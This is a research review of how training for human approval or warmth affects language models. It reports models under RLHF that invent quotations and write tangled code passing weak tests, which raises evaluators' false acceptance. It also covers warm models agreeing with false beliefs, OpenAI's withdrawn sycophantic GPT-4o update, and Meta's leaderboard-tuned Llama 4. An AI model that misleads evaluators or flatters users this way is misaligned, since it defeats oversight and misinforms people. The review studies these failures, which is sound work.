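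Their method also separates the preferences annotators express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally warm, the choices contain no information about warmth, and a reward model trained on them can still score warm answers oddly later. An audit that reports no preference for warmth should also report how often the paired answers differed in warmth.

The method still finds correlations, which have the same limits as any others. But the researchers also reversed the harmful votes in the LMArena data, which improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. This is evidence that those votes had affected what models learned.

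A single score per answer also averages over raters who want different things. If half of them add 0.6 for warmth and the other half subtract it, the reward model gives warmth no weight. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can adapt to a description of the user, such as someone who prefers warm, encouraging replies or tentative ones that state their limits. Movva and colleagues report that giving each annotator separate weights improved predictions on one dataset. In PRISM, participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length and disliked refusals, but Chen and colleagues found no reliable evidence that they differed consistently in their taste for positive sentiment or validation phrases.

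## What happens when models are trained for approval or for warmth

Developers train language models to earn high scores from reward models. This training can improve the answers or just make them look better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it makes wrong answers harder to catch. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether teaching a model to sound warm makes it less accurate. Other researchers have disputed both sets of results.

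### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

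The reading evaluators were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek Coder 7B for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of some reward. For reading, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and a specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers to the same kind of question.

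For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so training did not use them directly. Instead, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The test results correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

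The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Change in outputs approved (percentage points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
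| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the reading task with the general reward model, about 52% of answers were correct before training and 50% after. Guessing between two answers would give 50%.

If correctness stayed the same, the published figures imply that virtually all of the 14 extra approvals per 100 programs went to programs that didn't work. On the same assumption, about eight of the nine extra approvals in reading under the general reward model went to wrong answers, while under the specific reward model evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and about five fewer right ones. If evaluators had only become more willing to approve answers, they would normally have approved more right ones too, so they had probably become worse at telling right from wrong.

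Evaluators put no less effort into checking outputs from the trained model. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540). Most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, and the share who did ranged from 71% in one reading condition to 90% in programming.

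The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the problem was what the reward measured rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence invented after training was more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. The trained model also picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its arguments were more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy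 to spot.

In programming tasks, the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's typically failed the first test. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily follow its code and had to rely on their tests.

Wen and colleagues did not measure warmth, and it seems unlikely to have played a part. Code has no friendly tone, and in the published reading examples the model opened with the same flat sentence ("I think Answer B is right") before and after training. The invented statistics made answers seem more authoritative, which is closer to assertiveness, but false evidence is a change in content rather than presentation. The clearest change in presentation was that the code became less readable. The experiment is therefore evidence that training for approval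 can make errors harder to find, but not that it does so through a pleasant manner.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect reported in the original paper may come from major bugs in the training code. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code kept only the first 480 or so when it trained the model, and it gave the reward model no passage at all. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified between 86% and 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

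Under those conditions, the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so almost the only way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. The programming task had a milder form of this issue because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they removed the text that had originally been missing but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the older model or the prompts as well as the missing text. The critics repeated only one of the three training conditions and did not rerun the human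 evaluations.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent supervisors who have no time to check a long source. But their paper does not mention this and describes the training as a standard form of RLHF.

The reply is partly convincing, because many real raters cannot check what they are rating. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the correct answers. But it is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, particularly on questions where a model can earn the reward more easily by being right than by sounding right.

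### Training for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than ratings or a reward model. The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The researchers selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, with a balance of request types such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same.

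They trained five models on these rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a measure related to the one in *HumT DumT*, which compares how naturally a text follows phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the new answers to be warmer.

The models wrote free-text answers to questions on four subjects. Before the warmth training, they got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the subject.

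| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The two figures can't both describe all the models and tests, because an average can't be lower than every number in it. None of the four test averages reaches 10 either.

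The higher range must refer to particular combinations of model, test and user message, although the main article does not identify them. For example, increases of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 17 percentage points in five models would average 7.4. The average is the better guide to how warmth training affected answers to plain questions. It is also a substantial increase because the original models made few mistakes on some tests. Relative to each test's original error rate, the average increase was about 60%.

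The gap between the warm and original models was wider for some kinds of message. The researchers added statements about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the question. Some versions also included a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
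|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap between the warm models and the originals, while anger and happiness had no detectable effect on it. Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief. They may therefore serve someone who is sad and mistaken worse than ordinary test scores suggest, because those tests rarely include feelings or false beliefs.

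### Checks on the cause

Warmth training left the models' general abilities largely intact. They did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99.

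The most informative check was a "cold" version of the training, in which the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same ShareGPT replies, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

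Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. The figure was around 90% in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which had no cold version of GPT-4o. The cold GPT-4o needed a gentler training setting than the warm one, so the GPT-4o comparison is less exact than the others.

Even a clean comparison of warm and cold replies would not isolate the effect of friendliness, because rewriting a reply can also change its content. A concise rewrite may state the answer more directly, while a warm one may soften a correction or drop a caveat. The researchers compared only a sample of 50 warm rewrites with the originals. If some of the other rewrites had lost information, the models were trained on answers that were slightly worse as well as warmer.

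Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. At worst, when users stated false beliefs, the instruction lowered accuracy by 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B. Adding "be warm and caring" to a chatbot's instructions may therefore reduce its accuracy, but the loss is hard to predict.

### Was warmth to blame?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on warm replies should also have been compared with models trained on the same replies in their original wording. They trained both kinds, using ShareGPT replies and warm rewrites of them. If warmth causes the errors, training on the original wording should lower accuracy less. The table shows accuracy on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used, averaged over three models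 with about 8 billion parameters each (a Llama, a Qwen and a DeepSeek model).

| Test | Before training | Trained on original wording | Trained on warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original wording lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm wording. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to training the models on long conversations but testing them on single questions. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can lower accuracy in these small models without any change in tone.

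Shi and colleagues' results don't explain Ibrahim's. Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as Ibrahim, and the training itself did so much damage that a separate effect of warmth would be hard to see. Ibrahim's cold models were much larger than Shi's models and lost little or no accuracy, so a general loss from fine-tuning cannot account for the accuracy gap between the cold and warm models.

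The question formats also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers to all their main questions, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA. A model choosing from set options has little opportunity to soften a correction or go along with the user. Of the three tests, only TriviaQA had free-text answers in both studies. On that test, training on warm wording left the Llama and Qwen models 4 points less accurate than training on the original wording, but the DeepSeek model 9 points more accurate. With one training run per version, differences of this size may be due to chance.

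Together, the two studies suggest that some errors in small warm models come from fine-tuning in general. The evidence that warmth itself causes errors comes mainly from the larger models and the comparison with cold models.

### Warmth without the extra errors

The training material may matter more than the warmth. Shi and colleagues also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including mathematics, medical questions and requests for emotional support. Models trained on warm answers to these examples lost no more than one point on average on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. They were also warmer. On six automatic measures of empathy, they came first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original models and a version trained to vary its tone.

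However, many of the examples came from the training portions of the same datasets as the tests, so the models had already trained on similar questions. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot can't prepare it this way for every question users might ask.

The warm models also became less honest under pressure. The MASK test compares a model's stated beliefs with its answers when a prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Warm training lowered MASK scores by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Warm training can therefore make a model less likely to give the right answer even when it is still able to produce it.

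The varied-tone version used examples that were direct for mathematics, firm where the user was wrong, professional for medical questions and warm only for emotional support. It scored higher on MASK than the warm version in all three models, but it didn't reliably make them more empathetic. It also did little to reduce sycophancy. The largest improvement was in Llama, which avoided agreeing with the user in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

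Telling a model when to be warm can also help. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm throughout, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight instructions they tried.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the users' messages in training conversations to be blunt and sceptical, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation. This was meant to give models examples of staying friendly without giving in. Across four models, it made answers warmer and reduced harmful output compared with ordinary warmth training. Ordinary warmth training made two of the four models easier to trick into answering harmful requests than before.

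This is encouraging for safety but is weak evidence about factual accuracy, and scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. The measure of harm may also make a polite model look safer than it is, because it looked for typical refusal phrases. In one sample reply to a request for torture instructions, the model apologized, said it did not quite understand, and offered to help if the user explained further. Cheung and Yang present this as a warm refusal, although the model never declined the request.

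Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either approach.

### From raters' preferences to less accurate models

If raters reward warmth and warmth training adds errors, then training on their feedback could make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for their results. They also regard the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 as a sign that such trade-offs already affect deployed systems. But no experiment described here tests all the steps of this argument in one model.

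| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer a warm answer to an equally correct plain one | Measured, with conflicting results | PRISM raters gave almost no extra credit for cheerful wording, and people in other studies often preferred less human-like answers |
| A reward model learns this preference, and training on it makes a language model warmer | Inferred | Reward models pick up other preferences about wording, such as a dislike of hedging |
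| A warmer model makes more errors | Measured for imitation training, but disputed | Ibrahim and colleagues found more errors, while Shi and colleagues blame the training material |
| Raters miss enough of these errors to go on preferring the warmer model | Inferred | Evaluators missed many errors in assertive answers and in the persuasive arguments that Wen and colleagues studied, but neither experiment tested warm answers |

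Even a weak preference for warmth could give a less accurate model a higher average score. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a reward model, that being right adds 1.0 to an answer's score. If raters notice every mistake, a warm model that gets 7.43 more answers in 100 wrong loses an average of 0.074 per answer. Warmth can raise the score of every answer, including the right ones, so a bonus of just over 0.074 would be enough for the warm model to score higher overall. Raters with that preference would choose the warmer of two equally correct answers only about 52% of the time. If half of them missed errors, so that being right added only 0.47, a preference of about 51% would be enough.

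The evidence that raters like warmth is weak, but that does not rule out the problem. The earlier test of flattery was far too small to distinguish 52% from 50%. Catching every mistake would also not be enough to protect accuracy if raters gave even a small bonus for tone.

The calculation assumes that making a model warmer also makes it less accurate, as happened when models were trained to imitate warm examples. Reinforcement learning may work differently because it scores each answer separately. If the reward model can detect mistakes, answers that are both warm and right score highest, so training should favour them. But a warm answer with a mistake the reward model can't detect scores as well as a warm right one, so the reward doesn't discourage that mistake.

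Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B for empathy, with additional rewards for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs. This method is closer to feedback training than imitation is, but the evidence comes from a single run on one small model. The training also rewarded empathy deliberately, whereas ordinary raters may give warmth much less weight, or none.

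## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so this was a far larger trial of training on approval than any experiment. It is also harder to interpret, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and most of the evidence comes from two posts that it published afterwards.

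### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

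Before a launch, OpenAI runs four kinds of check.

| Check | What it involves | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Prepared test sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should | Some testers were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
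| Safety tests | Mostly attempts to get harmful help, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Not published, though a failure can block a launch |
| A/B test | A small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs, their choices between replies and how much they use it | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests specifically tracked it. The company had to choose between the favourable figures and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

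The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

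### Why users' approval was a poor test

OpenAI used users' approval to help train the model and then to help decide whether to launch it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. The test was therefore badly suited to catching this fault, and a larger one would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

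Averages can also hide harm that a few users do notice. Suppose the new model gives bad advice in 2 conversations out of 100, and those two users disapprove, though they would have approved of the old model's replies. If approval in the other 98 conversations rises by three percentage points, the new model still gains about one approval per 100 conversations. In practice, those two users might well approve of the bad advice, since people in the *Science* experiments preferred assistants that took their side.

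OpenAI now accepts that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, but their findings are easy to overrate. They did not explicitly raise sycophancy as a concern, and OpenAI did not say how many of them were uneasy or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If testers are often uneasy, delaying a launch each time would hold up many harmless updates. A vague complaint from an experienced tester may be more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to delay. In this case, a few hours of asking the model to endorse bad plans might have shown whether it was sycophantic.

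OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and let some users opt in to an early trial. It also said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up content) as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. In a post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but it will not help much with users who stay content with a chatbot that always takes their side.

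### Warmth, flattery and agreement in one update

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the friendly wording, the praise, the agreement or the answer itself. OpenAI's description of the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" could cover the first three. Sun and Wang needed four chatbots to distinguish compliments from agreement, and OpenAI has published nothing similar for this update. Although the episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, it does little to show that warm wording misled OpenAI.

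OpenAI also did not report whether the updated model gave more wrong answers to factual questions. The favourable offline tests suggest that there was no large increase. They are weaker evidence about conversations in which the user is upset or mistaken, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest increase in errors in their warm models.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

That same month, a model built to please also caused trouble on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417, but that score was for "an experimental chat version".

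That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public release soon noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled replies.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and said it would add the released model to the site and update its policies. By 12 April the released model was in 32nd place (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

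Meta replied that it had been testing different versions and had never hidden this one. The version's name did include "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the site did not specifically forbid customised models, but criticises Meta for giving no sign that the score was for a different model from the one people could download.

### What the 30 places can be put down to

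Voters on the same site rated both versions within about a week, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the versions rather than a change in voters' taste. The gap may also be smaller than it sounds because, as The Decoder points out, leaderboard scores often differ only slightly, so a modest drop in score can move a model down many places.

In the published battles, the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Length and formatting do not seem to explain all of its success, because it fell only from second place to fifth when LMArena (now called Arena) adjusted for them. Arena reports that the version also dropped when the adjustment included emojis and sentiment. That fits the idea that cheerfulness won votes, but Arena describes the analysis as observational, and cheerful answers may have been better in other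 ways.

The battles alone can't settle this. They show what voters saw and which answer they chose, but not why they chose it, and nobody had checked which answers were correct. The two answers in each battle also came from different models and differed in content.

There are duller explanations too. Meta's tuning may have made the experimental version's content more useful. The released version may also have suffered from technical teething troubles. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality that people were seeing on implementations that still needed stabilising. (He also denied a separate accusation, that Meta had trained its models on test questions.)

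The released model did better on other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models on an index of AI capabilities at the time of its release. The two lists contain different models, so its 15th and 32nd places are not directly comparable. Still, a model can do fairly well on tests with right answers and poorly with voters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did well on standard tests but ranked below older Qwen 2.5 models on LMArena that April.

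### Picking the most likeable version

Developers can also test many versions on voters before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing Llama 4. They argue that testing many versions and publishing only the best result inflates a developer's score. They acknowledge that some of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

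Part of such an advantage is luck, because one of 27 equally good versions will get the most favourable votes by chance. Arena replied that this effect is small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, an extra 11 points means winning about 51.6% of battles against an otherwise equal opponent instead of 50%. That could move a model up a few places where scores are close, but it seems unlikely to account for 30 places.

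New votes correct for luck, but not for voters' preference for a particular manner. If one of the 27 versions gets more votes because it is chattier, it will keep its lead when new votes come in. Arena considers helping developers identify their best models a benefit of the site, which is true if "best" means most useful. But where voters miss errors, the same process can favor answers whose errors are hard to notice.

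As of September 2025, LMArena's policy restricts its leaderboard to models that the public can use. Scores based on votes cast before a model's release are treated as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should keep people from again mistaking one model's score for another's. However, developers can still tune a model to win voters' approval and then release that same model.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was too cold

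In August 2025, four months after withdrawing a model for being too agreeable, OpenAI released GPT-5 and faced complaints that it was too distant. Users on Reddit and elsewhere objected that its answers were shorter and less engaging than GPT-4o's. They also found it slow, and even paying customers could send fewer prompts, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). Some suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to cut costs.

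OpenAI announced within days that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier because people had found it too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company's promise of "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more.

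OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 warmer drew a backlash of its own, as the full headline of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* noted. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer about to launch a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies.

It is hard to add a genuine touch without slipping into flattery. Opening most replies with "Good question" is just polite. The announcement did not explain what the sycophancy tests measured. A test of whether GPT-5 agrees with users' false beliefs would detect one kind of sycophancy but miss an increase in empty praise.

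Such phrases were also probably not what users had missed. PRISM raters gave almost no extra credit for validation such as "great question", but they rewarded length. People who call a model cold may partly mean that its answers are short, or may be used to the previous model. Changing the tone was a quick way to respond, whereas longer answers and higher limits cost money.

The complaints also do not show how many people preferred a warmer manner, because users who liked GPT-5's plainness had little reason to post about it until OpenAI changed it. The reaction does show the commercial pressure on a developer that has just reduced flattery. If customers experience the correction as a loss, the developer is likely to restore some warmth.

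### Limits of these records

OpenAI had a comparison group during its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, but it did not publish the figures, and the measures it listed covered approval and use, not correctness. Once every user had the new model, no comparison group remained, and the same was true after GPT-5's change of tone. If complaints fell after that change, the cause could have been the warmer wording, faster replies or users getting used to the model.

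The GPT-4o update combined at least three changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, which makes the cause of its sycophancy harder to find. Comparing the old model and the full update with versions that had only one or two of the changes would help to show whether user feedback caused sycophancy only in combination with the others. OpenAI's explanation that the changes caused it together is plausible, but the company called this an "early assessment" a week after the update went out.

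Outsiders can confirm some of what the companies reported. Users saw the flattering replies and the return of the earlier model, and anyone can read the battles that LMArena published. But outsiders cannot check what the expert testers said or how much weight OpenAI gave the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI wrote unusually frankly about its mistakes, but its explanation may still be incomplete, and the company had a reputation to repair.

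These episodes also came to light because users can recognise gushing praise and developers could see that the Maverick they had downloaded did not write like the one on the leaderboard. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because it sounds friendly or certain does not know it is wrong, so they have no reason to complain and may well press thumbs-up. An update that raised the false acceptance rate by a few points could therefore look like a success in both user feedback and leaderboard rankings.

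## Whether experts are swayed less than lay raters

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, while the users who tried it approved. This may suggest that expert raters can protect against the influence of a pleasing manner, but that depends on whether they are less swayed by tone, as well as whether they catch more errors. Experts could catch more errors than lay raters and still be just as swayed by tone. For example, a pharmacist may reject nearly every wrong answer about drug doses but still reject fewer of them when they sound kind.

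### Catching errors and resisting tone

Suppose that with a neutral tone, a lay rater accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while an expert accepts 85% and 5%. Suppose warmth moves each rater's threshold by a third of a standard deviation, as in the first section's example. The last row of the table shows how often each would pick a right answer over a wrong one. In that row's "warm" columns, only the wrong answer is warm.

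| | Lay, neutral | Lay, warm | Expert, neutral | Expert, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 72% | 5% | 9% |
| Right answer picked over wrong | 66% | 57% | 97% | 95% |

Warmth affects these two raters equally, but a researcher who compares their false acceptance rates could conclude otherwise. The expert seems more resistant in percentage points, with a rise of less than five against the lay rater's 12. But the expert's rate nearly doubles while the lay rater's rises by only a fifth, so a comparison of relative increases makes the expert seem less resistant. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by comparing how far the raters' thresholds moved.

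The expert is still a far more useful overseer than a lay rater who was immune to tone but accepted 60% of wrong answers would be. Her susceptibility to tone matters more in training, where even a small bonus for tone can favour a less accurate model.

Researchers would have to vary tone, correctness and expertise in the same experiment to test the second claim, and none of the studies below does so. Some compare experts with lay raters on the same material, and others change something other than tone, such as who supposedly wrote an answer.

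### The same replies, rated by both groups

The closest comparison concerns endorsement, not factual errors. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. For the human ratings, the researchers used 30 posts and their 90 replies. Each of 94 American adults read one post and its three replies without knowing that an AI had written the replies. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies without knowing which role had produced each one.

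Both groups looked for nine behaviours, three of which counted as endorsement: agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing with the user's moral view of other people, and intensifying the emotion. Both trained raters marked one of these three in 30 instances. A majority of lay raters marked it in only 18 of those (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

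The other six behaviours were ways of comforting the user or reframing (offering another way to see the situation). The table's last column is calculated from the other two and measures how well lay raters could tell whether a behaviour was present.

| Behaviour | Lay majority marked it when both experts had | Lay majority marked it when neither expert had | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 86% | 41% | 1.31 |
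| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.28 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 1.33 |

Chi and colleagues describe endorsement as a blind spot of preference-based evaluations. On these figures, though, lay raters could tell whether endorsement was present about as well as they could for comfort. They were more reluctant to report it. Perhaps they saw taking a friend's side as ordinary kindness and called it endorsement only in flagrant cases. If so, clearer instructions might help them as much as clinical training would.

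This calculation is rough because it pools different behaviours and uses the majority verdict of about three people per reply. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The trained raters found endorsement difficult too. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.80 for comforting but only 0.40 for endorsement, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.64. The 30 instances exclude every case the two raters disputed, so they are probably the clearer ones. This makes the lay raters' 12 misses more striking, but the disputes also mean that each expert would have "missed" some of what the other marked.

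On endorsement, the lay raters' average scores agreed with the experts' averages (0.41) about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the lay raters, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual judgements.

Lay raters found the model about equally helpful as a friend and as a therapist, scoring it 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. But across the nearly 9,000 replies in the full study, it endorsed users' accounts more and reframed them less as a friend than as a therapist. Both roles were more comforting than the model without a role, and a rater who looked only for comfort would have had little reason to prefer one role to the other.

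The paper reports no helpfulness ratings from the trained raters, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred the therapist. They may have noticed the friend's endorsement and liked the replies anyway, since a user who has been treated badly may deserve someone's agreement. The roles also changed the content of the replies as well as their tone. The experiment therefore shows that lay raters overlooked something that trained raters saw, but it does not show that a friendly tone caused the oversight or that training protects against such oversights.

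### Who is being generous?

Lay raters also tend to see more empathy than experts do. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another human tried to help. Three communication experts and a larger pool of crowdworkers answered the same questions about each conversation. The questions came from three published methods of assessing empathy and a new one developed by the researchers. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 components assessed.

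In one conversation, the helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowdworkers, one said it validated the person's emotions, one that it encouraged them to say more, one that it demonstrated understanding, and one that it dismissed their emotions. In 48% of the conversations from that set that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

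Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters go by what the helper seems to have meant. If that is right, warm wording should sway them easily, because it mainly signals good intentions. But the researchers did not vary the wording, and they also mention other explanations. The crowdworkers may have put in less effort, and most had no training in the theories behind the questions.

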